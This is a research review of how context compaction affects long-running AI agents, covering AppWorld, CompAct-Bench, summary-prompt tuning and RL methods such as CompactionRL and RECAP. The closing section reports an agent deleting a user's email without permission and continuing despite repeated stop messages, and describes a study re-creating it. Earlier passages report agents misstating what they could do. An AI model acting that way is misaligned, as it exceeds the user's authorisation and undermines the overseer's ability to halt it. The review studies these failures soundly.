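Singh's evidence lock made a judge decide from notes after the original answers were removed. Compaction similarly makes a long-running agent work from a summary of its history, but the agent can often look up what it lost, such as by reopening the contacts app to find a phone number. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied compaction under these conditions in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, where missing facts alone should do limited damage.

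They used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands in simulated apps. *ProST* (2025) describes it as having nine apps, including Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo, with data for about 100 users and 750 tasks. The agent writes short pieces of Python code and sees what they return. It can reread an app's documentation or repeat a search at any time. The variables it creates stay available, so a list of payments can remain in the program after it is no longer in the agent's context.

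### Two compactions of one history

The harness always keeps three things word for word: the agent's instructions, the task, and the latest turn, which is the newest action and its result. Everything else is subject to a length limit. Let *P* be the instructions and task, *e* the latest turn, *H* the rest of the history and *B* the budget in tokens. The next context is then:

*P + H + e*, if *H* is no longer than *B*

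*P + S(H) + e*, if *H* is longer than *B*

*S(H)* is a model's summary of *H*. After the first compaction, *H* begins with the previous summary, so the second summary partly summarizes the first. Truncation follows the same rule but replaces *S(H)* with the newest complete turns that fit in the budget.

*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, includes an AppWorld task in which the user wants to know how much money their coworkers have sent them on Venmo since February 1. The first compaction below is invented for illustration, and the second is real.

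1. The agent logs in to Venmo and reads how to search for payments. *H* exceeds the budget, and the first summary reads "Logged in. Next: fetch payments received since February 1."
2. The agent fetches 36 payments, which add up to 1,676. *H* now consists of the first summary and these newer turns, and it exceeds the budget again.
3. The second summary lists the 36 payments as retrieved and gives 1,676 as the answer.

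The agent had not yet checked which senders were coworkers. The researchers ran it three times from the context just before the second compaction, and each time it looked up the coworkers in the phone's contacts and gave the correct answer, 786. They also ran it three times from the summary. In two of those runs, the agent acted on the summary and submitted 1,676 immediately, even though the context still contained the task word for word, including the restriction to coworkers.

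### Summaries compared with truncation

Min and colleagues first compared truncation with summaries at several token budgets. Truncation matched or slightly beat summaries at 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. At the smallest budget, summaries reached 72.8% and truncation reached 42.2%.

The near-tie at the largest budget is unsurprising, because many histories would have fitted without any cutting. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) reports that MiniMax-M3's longest input per AppWorld task, including the fixed instructions, averaged about 13,800 tokens when nothing was removed. The result at 4,000 tokens is more surprising, but it came from AppWorld's training and development tasks and did not hold on the 168 test tasks.

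The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved with small budgets of 4,096 tokens on AppWorld and 2,048 on the other two benchmarks. The first two rows come from Min and colleagues, the OfficeBench rows from Min and Chen, and the remaining two from *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. Each model wrote its own summaries using prompts from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework.

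| Benchmark and model | Full history | Truncation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 85.7 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| AppWorld, Kimi K2.7 Code | 82.7 | 58.3 | 46.1 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 84.1 | 53.2 | 78.6 |
| OfficeBench (office work), MiniMax-M3 | 82.1 | 68.8 | 84.2 |
| OfficeBench (office work), GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.1 | 62.1 | 78.9 |
| τ²-Bench (retail customer service), GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.8 | 64.2 | 74.2 |

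Summaries beat truncation in five of the six rows, by 8 to 25 points. Kimi scored 12 points lower with summaries than with truncation. It may have written poor summaries or used them poorly, and the experiment can't distinguish the two because the same model wrote and used them.

An agent also needs extra steps to look up information it has lost. On AppWorld's hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna took an average of 14.4 steps with its full history, 24.4 with summaries and 42.8 with truncation. Min and colleagues capped every run at 50 steps, so an agent that lost too much information could run out of steps and fail, even if all of that information was recoverable.

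Summarizing a coding agent's history may not be worth the extra effort. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found in *The Complexity Trap* that hiding old tool results worked about as well as having a model summarize the history. Hiding results removes less than truncation does, since the agent can still read its earlier actions and what it wrote at the time.

### Solved once but not twice

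Min and colleagues found that as the token budget shrank, the gap widened between the tasks an agent solved in at least one of two runs and those it solved in both. The table gives these figures for MiniMax-M3 on the AppWorld test tasks with a budget of 4,096 tokens. The last row shows the results with a summary prompt that an earlier method had tuned for AppWorld.

| History | Solved at least once | Solved twice | Gap |
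|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.0% | 77.4% | 16.6 points |
| Truncated | 74.4% | 53.0% | 21.4 points |
| OpenClaw summary | 83.3% | 59.5% | 23.8 points |
| Summary with the tuned prompt | 80.4% | 44.6% | 35.8 points |

The gap is the share of tasks that the agent solved in exactly one of its two runs. If each run solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of exactly one success is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero for tasks the agent always or never solves and highest at *p* = 50%. Suppose compaction lowers *p* from 100% to 80%. The agent still solves the task at least once in 96% of pairs of runs, but succeeds both times in only 64%. A growing gap therefore suggests that compaction makes the agent less reliable on many tasks it can still solve, as one would expect if the agent can recover what it needs but doesn't always do so.

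The gap would widen somewhat whenever success fell from a high level, whatever the cause. Comparing the last row with truncation is more informative because the two methods had nearly the same average success, 62.5% and 63.7%. The agent with summaries still solved more tasks at least once and fewer tasks twice. One likely reason is that truncation turns the same history into the same text every time, while a model writes a different summary each time. A good summary can save a run that would have failed under truncation, and a bad one can cause a run that was going well to fail.

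### The same decision with different histories

Success rates combine the effects of many compactions and many later choices, so Min and colleagues also compared what the agent did at the same decision point when given different forms of its history.

An AppWorld agent has to declare its task complete, so one test measured how often it stopped when it had already finished. It did so in 66.6% of samples with its full history, 77.2% with truncation and 44.6% with a summary. Truncation did best even though it discards the older turns, which suggests that missing information isn't the main problem. It keeps the latest turns verbatim, and those turns show that the work is done. The OpenClaw summary prompt asks for a numbered list of next steps, which may encourage an agent to look for more to do. A context that made the agent stop too readily would also score well on this test, so truncation's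 lead over the full history isn't necessarily an improvement.

A second test measured how far the agent's actions diverged from those it took with the full history.

| Recent events in the context | Divergence from full-history actions |
|---|---|
| Word for word | 0.149 |
| Summarized | 0.233 |
| Omitted | 0.289 |

Leaving out the recent events raised the divergence by 0.140, and summarizing them raised it by 0.084, so by this measure a summary lost 60% of the benefit of having them verbatim. These increases are more informative than the absolute divergence values, because a model that samples its actions will sometimes diverge from itself even with an identical context. More divergence also does not necessarily mean more error. In the stopping test, agents did better, at least on that test's measure, with less than the full history.

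The third test measured harm more directly. At 590 compactions, the researchers restored the apps to their state at that moment and let the agent continue separately from the old context and the compacted one. They counted an action as blocked if AppWorld returned an execution error. At the first step, the compacted context led to an average of 10.8 more blocked actions per 100 restarts. This difference excludes the errors the agent makes with either context.

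*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) also found that errors appeared early in other tasks. The study let an agent continue with its full history while a second call wrote a summary, then compared the two. In web searches, 97% of the errors caused by summaries first appeared at the agent's next step. In software repairs, 60% did so at the next step and 88% within three steps.

### Whether the agent loses its place

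Min and colleagues attribute these results to the agent losing its place in the task. The facts may still be in the summary or otherwise available, but recent events guide the agent's next action less strongly than when it could read them in sequence. It then repeats a search, calls a function too early, or keeps working after it has finished.

They could not rule out other explanations, because a summary changes several things at once. It drops exact values, may introduce mistakes, turns a sequence of actions and results into lists under headings, and often adds instructions about what to do next. In one early trial, a summary contained the wrong name for a variable, which caused the agent's code to fail. The agent could have made that error even if it knew exactly where it was in the task.

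Another case in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* also looks like lost detail. The agent had to read an internet bill and ask the user's roommates for their shares. Before compaction, it had read how to log in to the file and phone apps. The summary recorded that it had read this but didn't give the commands in a usable form. The agent succeeded in every continuation, but it averaged 14 steps from the summary, compared with 9 from the old context, because it reopened the documentation and logged in to each app separately. It had mainly lost the commands, though a developer who saw only the repeated work might conclude that it had lost its place in the task.

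Chen, Pan and colleagues classified about 90% of the failures caused by compaction as omissions of information. Among the failed runs in *CompAct-Bench* (2026), agents repeated completed work 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary left out something critical, and 13.8 points more often when it did not accurately record progress. These are correlations, and harder tasks could produce both worse summaries and more repeated work.

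Omission and loss of place can also overlap. If a summary leaves out "I have already checked this", the missing information is the agent's place in the task. Invented content is a separate problem, and Min and Chen traced many failures to plans that the summarizing model had made up. To isolate loss of place, researchers could compare how agents behave when given the same facts, exact values and next steps as a sequence of events or as a summary.

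### A coding agent that had already decided

None of these tests measured whether an agent kept a particular decision. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) did. Its case came from coding sessions that an internal tool had generated in bulk, with one model developing software and another playing the user. The simulated user complained that text copied with the mouse from the window of Pi, a coding agent, contained stray line breaks and spaces, and asked for an extension to fix this. The developing model, Qwen3.8-27B, investigated and decided in its reasoning trace to intercept Pi's own copy function. The harness compacted the history before the model had written any of the extension. The model then wrongly told the user that an extension could not do this, and built a workaround.

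The researchers saved the session as it stood just before the compaction and restarted it many times with different methods. They counted a run as keeping the decision if its finished code intercepted the copy function.

| What the agent received | Runs that kept the decision |
|---|---|
| The full history | 15 of 15 |
| Pi's default summary, written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| A mechanical digest of requests, files and recent events, with a search tool | 12 of 35 |
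| All user messages and the agent's visible text verbatim, with a tool that could search the old reasoning | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but with the old reasoning excluded from searches | 40 of 70 |

No method put the reasoning that stated the decision into the new context. Pi doesn't show that reasoning to the model that writes the summary, and the other methods remove it, so the agent had to find its decision with the search tool, infer it from other text or make it again. Most runs that kept the decision rebuilt it from Pi's code.

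The agent's visible text apparently helped it do this. After the decision, the agent had written that it would check how extensions connect to Pi's interface, which hinted at the plan without stating it. Among the 70 runs in the last row, the agent repeated or paraphrased that sentence in 28 and kept the decision in 75% of those, compared with 45% of the other 42. But the agent may have been more careful in general in those 28 runs.

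These results fit the idea that the agent lost track of where it was in its reasoning. Pi's code was available in every run, and agents almost always had to reread it to keep the decision, but rereading wasn't enough. Across the compacted Qwen runs, agents that had already thought of intercepting the copy function before they reread the code kept the decision in 65 of 76 cases, compared with 38 of 86 for agents that reread it without the idea. In most runs that dropped the decision, the agent concluded that it couldn't be carried out. Uncompacted agents sometimes had this doubt too, but they could see how they had resolved it and usually moved on within a step or two. After compaction, agents had the doubt again but could no longer see how they had resolved it, so they reopened a settled question although nothing had changed.

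With the newer GPT-6.1 Terra, the decision survived in none of the 20 runs that used Pi's default summary and in 14 of the 20 that used the verbatim text without access to old reasoning. All of Terra's summaries described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept copying.

Woolford and Suzuki designed the verbatim method themselves, and all their runs start from one moment in one session. But they registered their main predictions in advance, and they didn't tell the models that scored the code which method had produced it. The failure of the mechanical digest is a reason for caution when comparing summaries with truncation, because cutting a history by fixed rules protected the decision only when the rules kept the agent's own account of its work.

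### Rewriting the summary prompt

Min and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by changing only the prompt that asks for the summary. Their method, TRACE, leaves both the agent and the summarizing model as they are. It has four steps:

1. Choose 12 compactions from AppWorld's training tasks that led to blocked actions, covering different kinds of error.
2. Write three summaries at each one and let the agent continue from each. Score them by how many blocked or repeated actions follow, relative to a continuation from the old context, and keep the best and the worst.
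3. Show the 12 pairs to a model, which writes five new versions of the summary prompt. It learns which summary in each pair was better but not what the agent did afterwards.
4. Run each version twice on every development task and choose the one with which the agent solves the most tasks both times.

In early trials, the model in the third step drew false lessons from the pairs. After seeing a failure caused by a wrong variable name, it often added a rule that variables don't survive compaction, although in AppWorld they do. The researchers then gave it the agent's instructions so that it could check its rules against them. The tuned prompt in the earlier table contains the same mistake. It tells the agent that memory resets and that it must recreate its variables, which may partly explain why the prompt did so badly.

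The next table compares TRACE's prompt with OpenClaw's on the test tasks. The researchers developed TRACE's prompt with MiniMax-M3 and used it unchanged with Kimi.

| Model and history | Average success | Solved twice |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3, full history | 85.7% | 77.4% |
| MiniMax-M3, OpenClaw prompt | 71.4% | 59.5% |
| MiniMax-M3, TRACE prompt | 77.1% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, full history | 82.7% | 73.8% |
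| Kimi K2.7 Code, OpenClaw prompt | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, TRACE prompt | 84.5% | 79.2% |

TRACE recovered about 40% of what MiniMax-M3 had lost to compaction. On hard tasks, the agent took about as many steps as with its full history and used less than half the context. Kimi gained 38 points and scored slightly higher than it had with its full history. Its poor result with the OpenClaw prompt was therefore not an unavoidable effect of summarizing.

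Part of the gain may come from AppWorld-specific hints in the new prompt. The prompt names the app that holds the user's passwords, explains how to look up a coworker and gives the command that ends a task. The summarizing model can copy these hints into the summary, where the agent will read them. That could explain why an agent with a summary did better than one with the full history. The prompt might therefore help much less in a different environment, and the researchers tested it only on AppWorld.

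Under OpenClaw's prompt for updating a summary, the model must preserve every earlier decision with a brief rationale. Under TRACE's new prompt, the model keeps a line only if it would change what the agent does in a later step, and drops a decision whose consequence already appears elsewhere in the summary. For example, the clinic agent's summary might list "store the booking in the SQLite file" as the next step, so the model would drop the line explaining why the agent chose SQLite. The agent would probably still write the right code and finish sooner, but the summary would no longer show when to reconsider the choice. In AppWorld, the agent gets the whole task at the start, so the scores don't measure that loss.

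The follow-up study's revised prompt instead asks the model to mark inferences as tentative. At the Venmo compaction, the new summaries kept the total of 1,676 but included a note that the agent had not confirmed it as the coworkers' total. In all three continuations, the agent then checked the contacts and answered 786. Three fresh summaries with the original prompt all led to the wrong answer. On the AppWorld test tasks, the revised prompt raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average success from 78.6% to 84.7%, about the same as with the full history.

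*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* also found that serious harm is concentrated in a few compactions. On OfficeBench, the researchers ran the agent nine times from just before and nine times from just after each of 211 compactions. The success rate was the same before and after 184 of them, and fell by half or more after only four. Harmful summaries are often partly due to chance. When the researchers used the original prompt to summarize the same history again at seven AppWorld compactions that had lowered success, the original mistake did not recur in three of them.

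## Plans written into summaries, and agents trained to write them

In the Venmo case, the summary created a decision rather than losing one, by presenting an unchecked total as the answer. Compaction prompts make this mistake more likely by including requests for plans as well as facts. Min and Chen collected 29 such prompts from agent systems' official repositories and documentation in October 2026, and 21 of them include requests for decisions or next steps. The prompt in OpenAI's Codex CLI, for example, includes "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". Min and Chen left out systems that don't publish their prompts, including Claude Code.

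### Entries without a source

Min and Chen then examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna had written with OpenClaw's prompt on AppWorld's training tasks. They called an entry supported if a tool result or the previous summary established its content. Jev, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability instead of text, labeled all the entries.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
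|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open tasks | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These shares are upper bounds, because Jev often misses a source that exists. The last figure is also high because OpenClaw copies the user's task into that section of every summary, and the task doesn't count as a source. These copies alone could make up almost half of the section.

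Of the agent's 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen set aside nine because the task's reference solution was faulty. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. No tool result supported 22 of these entries, and tool results contradicted another three. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including those the friend hadn't asked for. In another, the user only wanted a refund, but the summary included an extra step to report the resulting transaction. The agent submitted the transaction number as an answer, although the task didn't call for an answer.

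Nine of the 29 cases come from variants of one task, so the evidence is less varied than the total suggests. Min and Chen also traced only failed runs. Successful runs might follow summary entries just as often, since an agent that has lost its history has to rely on the summary either way. Unsupported entries were also correct almost as often as supported ones (90.6% versus 92.2%).

### A plan that hardens over two summaries

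A plan can become firmer without any new evidence. Suppose a clinic's manager asks an agent to let patients cancel bookings, and the agent considers what to do with a canceled booking.

| Moment | Text in the agent's context |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | "Deleting the booking might be simplest, but first I should check whether the monthly report counts cancellations." |
| First summary | "Open tasks: delete canceled bookings; check monthly report." |
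| Second summary | "Decisions: canceled bookings are deleted. Open tasks: write the delete function." |

Between the two summaries, the agent worked on the cancellation page and learned nothing about the report. The first summary dropped "might", and the second dropped the check and moved the plan to the list of decisions. The agent now writes the delete function, and the monthly report no longer includes cancellations. Nothing in the context distinguishes this decision from the choice of SQLite, which the agent made after comparing the alternatives.

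It isn't clear how often this happens. Only 20.5% of the unsupported decisions and open tasks in Min and Chen's summaries reappeared in the next summary. Each summary still contained about four, because the model kept writing new ones. But the researchers counted an entry as reappearing only if its wording was nearly identical, so they could have missed a plan that changed from "perhaps delete" to "delete".

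### Removing unsupported entries

Min and Chen's remedy, source-judged compaction, filters each new summary before the agent sees it. The software splits the summary into entries and searches the old tool results for passages related to each one. Jev then estimates the probability that an entry contains information from those results or from the previous summary, rather than just a plan, a decision or an interpretation of the task. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the rest unchanged. The next compaction uses this filtered version as its previous summary.

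The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three of its runs.

| Benchmark and model | Ordinary summary | Filtered summary | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 73.8 |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

The filter removed 13–21% of entries. Average success rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by 1.0 point in the fourth. When the summarizing model, rather than Jev, judged its own entries, the results were worse than with no filter in three of the four settings.

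If unsupported entries are usually correct, deleting them probably helps because the agent can still read the user's task. One user asked for a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The ordinary summary recorded a decision to omit meditation, so the agent deleted the meditation line from the log instead of changing the answer to "no", and it failed in two of three runs. Without that entry, the agent went back to the user's own words and succeeded every time.

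The filter could work less well for the clinic agent because it might delete a bare entry such as "use SQLite", which contains only a decision. It would be more likely to keep an entry about an existing SQLite file, which a tool result supports. Min and Chen acknowledge that in longer conversations the user's earlier messages would also have to count as sources, but they didn't test such conversations. A plan that the filter misses once is also harder to catch later. If the filter misses "delete canceled bookings" in the first summary, that summary can count as the source for the same entry in the second.

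### Successful runs, cut and resumed

*CompAct-Bench* measures how well different models summarize the same histories for the same agent. Its 200 tasks are 79 web-search questions, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks. The researchers had an agent attempt each candidate task three times and kept only those it solved every time. They cut one successful run per task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. Each of twelve models then shortened the history before the cut to about a tenth of its length.

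The original agent resumed three times from each summary, with the task's wording unchanged and its files or other environment as they were at the cut. It could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 for search and software tasks and GPT-5.5 Codex for office tasks.

With summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve models, the agent finished 68.5% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash followed at 65.5%, and the average was 56.7%. Compaction may not account for the whole drop from 100%. The researchers had selected tasks on which the agent succeeded three times, and a fourth attempt at some of them might have failed even with the full history. The action limit also ruled out slower routes. In one search, the agent had only three actions left, and it used all three no matter which model wrote the summary.

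The timing of the cut affected search and software tasks differently. The table shows the average success rate with summaries from all twelve models, and the rate when the agent received no history or summary.

| Task and condition | Cut at 25% | Cut at 50% | Cut at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with a summary | 52.9% | 42.6% | 34.6% |
| Search, with nothing | 26.9% | 15.4% | 7.4% |
| Software, with a summary | 64.0% | 72.7% | 86.1% |
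| Software, with nothing | 66.7% | 58.1% | 71.9% |

A software agent can see some of its earlier decisions in the files it has edited. The average success rate was 86.9% on tasks with an edit before the cut and 53.0% on tasks without one. A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so the summary has to preserve more of them as the search goes on.

GPT-5.6 Sol compared the summaries with the original histories and labeled their errors. The researchers reviewed a subset of its labels. The next table separates failed runs that stopped early from those that used up their actions.

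| Error in the summary | Runs that stopped early | Runs that used up their actions |
|---|---|---|
| Presented an open question as settled | 56.7% | 46.0% |
| Misstated what was done or still to do | 55.2% | 44.6% |
| Left out an important fact | 47.8% | 48.8% |
| Contradicted the evidence | 40.3% | 35.2% |
| Changed a goal or restriction | 25.4% | 24.3% |
| Lost or reopened a settled question | 0.0% | 3.6% |

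Summaries that treated an open question as settled were thus common in failed runs, especially those that ended too soon. But these counts cover only failures, so they don't show how often the agent succeeded despite the same errors. Failed runs with such summaries were also only 5.2 percentage points more likely than other failed runs to act on an unverified idea.

In one search, a summary presented a tentative match as the answer. The question asked about a school with a Latin name, formed in the 1990s from a girls' school and a boys' school. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which had the right kind of merger but a Hebrew name. In the original run, the agent kept looking and found Veritas College in South Africa. When it continued from GLM 5.3 Flash's summary, which had the heading "Answer Identified", it submitted the wrong girls' school two actions later.

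More cautious summaries often failed too. Several mentioned the problem with the name, and the agent dropped Emmanuel but settled on another unsuitable school. Before the cut, the agent had also added "gold rush town" to some of its search queries, and all twelve summaries wrongly presented this as part of the question, which restricted the later search. The agent still had the actual question in its context but didn't always notice the difference.

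In another search, the harmful summaries weakened a decision. The agent had rejected a medical article because it had eight authors and the question required seven. All twelve summaries recorded the number of authors. Four either treated the article as rejected or didn't ask the agent to check it again, and the agent succeeded with all four, sometimes within six actions. The other eight left open whether the article qualified. With three of them, the agent succeeded after 22–36 actions, and with the other five it used up all 39. A summary therefore has to preserve how certain a conclusion was as well as the fact behind it.

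### Training an agent on its own summaries

*CompAct-Bench* used prompts to direct its summarizers, but developers can also train an agent to write and use summaries. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training raises the probability of the tokens it wrote in attempts that went better than expected. MEM1, an early system from 2025, learned this way to maintain an internal memory as it worked. Later methods trained agents on runs interrupted by ordinary compaction.

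Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, trained a model both to do the task and to write the summaries:

1. The agent works on a programming task until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context remain.
2. The same model summarizes the history. It continues from the system instructions, the summary and the last two turns, and it can compact up to three times.
3. At the end, a program checks whether the agent completed the task. Every part of the run, including each summary, shares that reward.
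4. A second model, the critic, predicts at each point how well the run will go. Training compares its predictions with the result to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went than expected.

Training does not score the summary's quality separately. If the agent writes a good summary but then makes a mistake and the run fails, training penalizes the summary along with the mistake. It also rewards a bad summary if the run succeeds. Training has to average out such cases over many runs.

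The researchers made two adjustments so that the summaries would receive a suitable amount of credit. First, they gave every token equal weight, because weighting every segment equally would favor runs with many compactions. Second, they reduced the credit for earlier parts of the run:

*adjusted advantage = (γλ)ᴺ × advantage within the segment*

*N* is the number of trained tokens that the model writes after the segment, and *γλ* is slightly less than 1. If *γλ* is 0.9999 and *N* is 10,000, the factor is about 0.37. Without this adjustment, training would treat every summary as if the task ended right after it.

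The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with compaction in use. GLM-4.7-Flash is the smaller model.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
| With compaction, summaries not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
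| With compaction, summaries trained | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

Including the summaries in training added 1.5–1.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.5–7.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The summaries grew longer and more detailed when the researchers included them in training, and shorter when they left them out.

GLM-5.2 ranked ninth of the twelve summarizers in *CompAct-Bench*, at 52.0%, even though its developers trained it with CompactionRL. These facts are compatible because CompactionRL trains a model to continue from its own summaries, whereas in *CompAct-Bench* GLM-5.2 wrote summaries for other models.

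### Rewarding a summary for the actions that follow

A final reward gives little information about any single summary in a long run, so *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) adds a more direct training signal. The signal comes from a comparison similar to the one Min and colleagues used to measure how far an agent's actions diverged after compaction.

After a compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token it writes, the training software also computes how likely the same model would have been to write that token with the old history in front of it. The token's credit is:

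*log(probability with the old history / probability with the summary)*

Suppose the clinic agent is about to name a database. With its old history, it would write "SQLite" with probability 95% and "PostgreSQL" with probability 5%. With a summary that omits the choice, the probabilities are 40% and 60%. If it writes "PostgreSQL", the credit is log(0.05/0.60), or −2.48, so training makes that word less likely. If it writes "SQLite", the credit is 0.86. The distortion at this point is the average loss of credit, 0.60 × 2.48 − 0.40 × 0.86 = 1.14.

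The summary itself gets more credit when it leads to less distortion than summaries from other attempts at the same task. Both kinds of credit are added to the reward for completing the task. The comparison requires no extra runs, because the software only recomputes probabilities for text the agent has already written.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to search for information and repair software with a context of 32,000 tokens.

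| Training signal besides task success | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Credit for summaries only | 56.7% | 47.9% |
| Credit for later actions only | 60.3% | 47.1% |
| Both | 62.8% | 51.1% |

The full method gained more than four points on each benchmark. Giving credit only for the summaries did not help consistently, so the method seems to work partly by teaching the agent how to act when it has only a summary. The software result also depended on how much weight the new signals received. The researchers tried four weights and chose the one that performed best on separate validation tasks. With two of the other three, the agent scored slightly lower than when it was trained on task success alone.

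RECAP comes closer to preserving decisions than a final reward does, but it also preserves bad ones. It rewards a summary for leading to the actions the model would have taken with the old history, whether or not those actions were right. At a second compaction, the old history begins with the first summary. If that summary turned a tentative plan into a decision, the second summary is rewarded for leading to the same actions, and the first is not penalized for the later distortion.

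### Checking the next steps and choosing the moment

Developers can also compare a summary with the agent's behavior without training the agent. Chen, Pan and colleagues built this check into Slipstream, a system in which the agent keeps working from its full history until the summary is ready. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts that the agent's latest steps relied on and whether it supports the same plan. If the judge scores the summary below 7 out of 10, the software repairs it before the agent uses it.

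In one coding task, the agent had removed calls to a function from one file and had to leave another file alone. The summary included an instruction to remove the function "everywhere", and the agent broke the code. With the full history, it would have started testing instead. The check for the plan is meant to catch summaries that change the plan in this way.

Slipstream solved 2.6–8.8 percentage points more software tasks than ordinary compaction, and 1.3–4.6 points more web-search tasks. It also shortened runs by 11–40%, because the agent didn't have to wait for the summary. A version that accepted every summary unchecked was about as accurate as ordinary compaction, so the accuracy gain came from the judge. The judge rejected only 5.4–8.5% of summaries in software tasks and 1.0–3.5% in search tasks, but even rare repairs could matter if agents compact several times per task.

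Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed when compaction happens instead, in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*. Most harnesses compact at a fixed length, which may fall in the middle of a calculation or search. Their harness regularly prompts the agent to decide whether to compact, using a short list of conditions. The agent should compact when it has resolved part of the task or is converging on an answer, and wait when it is partway through a derivation or stuck. It must quote its own work to support its choice.

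The table shows average accuracy on three sets of search questions.

| Model | No compaction | Compaction at a fixed length | Agent chooses, with conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 54.6% | 59.3% | 63.9% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 48.9% | 54.7% | 59.2% |

Without the list of conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 41.0%, no better than with a fixed length. Compacting after the agent has resolved a question may leave fewer tentative plans that could be misstated in the summary, although the study didn't examine this.

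### Whether the agents kept their decisions

These six studies mainly measured final success. Like the quality of a chat reply, final success can stay the same even when a model drops an earlier decision.

Li, Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring how often a model changes its decisions. They had Qwen3-4B solve competition problems with twelve summaries at fixed intervals and recorded its answer each time. After a summary, the answer changed from wrong to correct 1,486 times and from correct to wrong 1,009 times. Accuracy rose only from 38.9% to 41.4%, but would have reached 52.9% if the software had skipped the summary whenever the current answer was correct. The model also did new work after each summary, so the summaries may not have caused all of the changed answers.

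In the *CompactionRL* study, Claude Opus 5 scored summaries from 79 software tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries from the full method averaged 3.52, compared with 3.30 from a model trained without compaction. The score for preserving the task's requirements rose from 3.67 to 4.00, but the score for preserving past failures and rejected approaches rose only from 3.38 to 3.48. Even when a summary records a rejected approach, the agent might try it again.

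None of the six studies reports a test like Mouseli and Moayedi's measure of update sensitivity, in which a new event should overturn an earlier decision. RECAP and Slipstream could therefore favor summaries that omit the reasons for a decision, as TRACE's prompt can. If the clinic agent's summary gave only the next step, the agent would act as it would with its full history, so RECAP would measure little distortion. Slipstream's judge would be given only about four steps in a typical software task, and those steps might not show why the agent chose SQLite.

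## Standing instructions lost from the context or ignored within it

If the clinic's manager tells the agent to ask before deleting any booking, and the agent agrees, that is also a commitment, and it lasts until the manager withdraws it, perhaps hundreds of turns later. The agent can check which database it chose by looking in the project's files, but there might be no file that records the instruction to ask before deleting. If a summary then omits the instruction, the agent cannot recover it.

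### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox without permission. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Yue had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. In a post that Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, Yue says she told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks in a small test inbox.

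Yue's screenshots show that she sent several messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept issuing commands. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

The cause is less certain. Yue wrote that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. Another user suspected instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A lost instruction wouldn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue sent new orders to stop, although those messages may not have reached the model while it was running commands.

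### Repeating the inbox case

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, re-created the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. The researchers ran the agent to this point 20 times, then continued each run separately with five different phrases from a scripted user, such as "Keep going", for a total of 100 continuations. The scripted user never approved a deletion.

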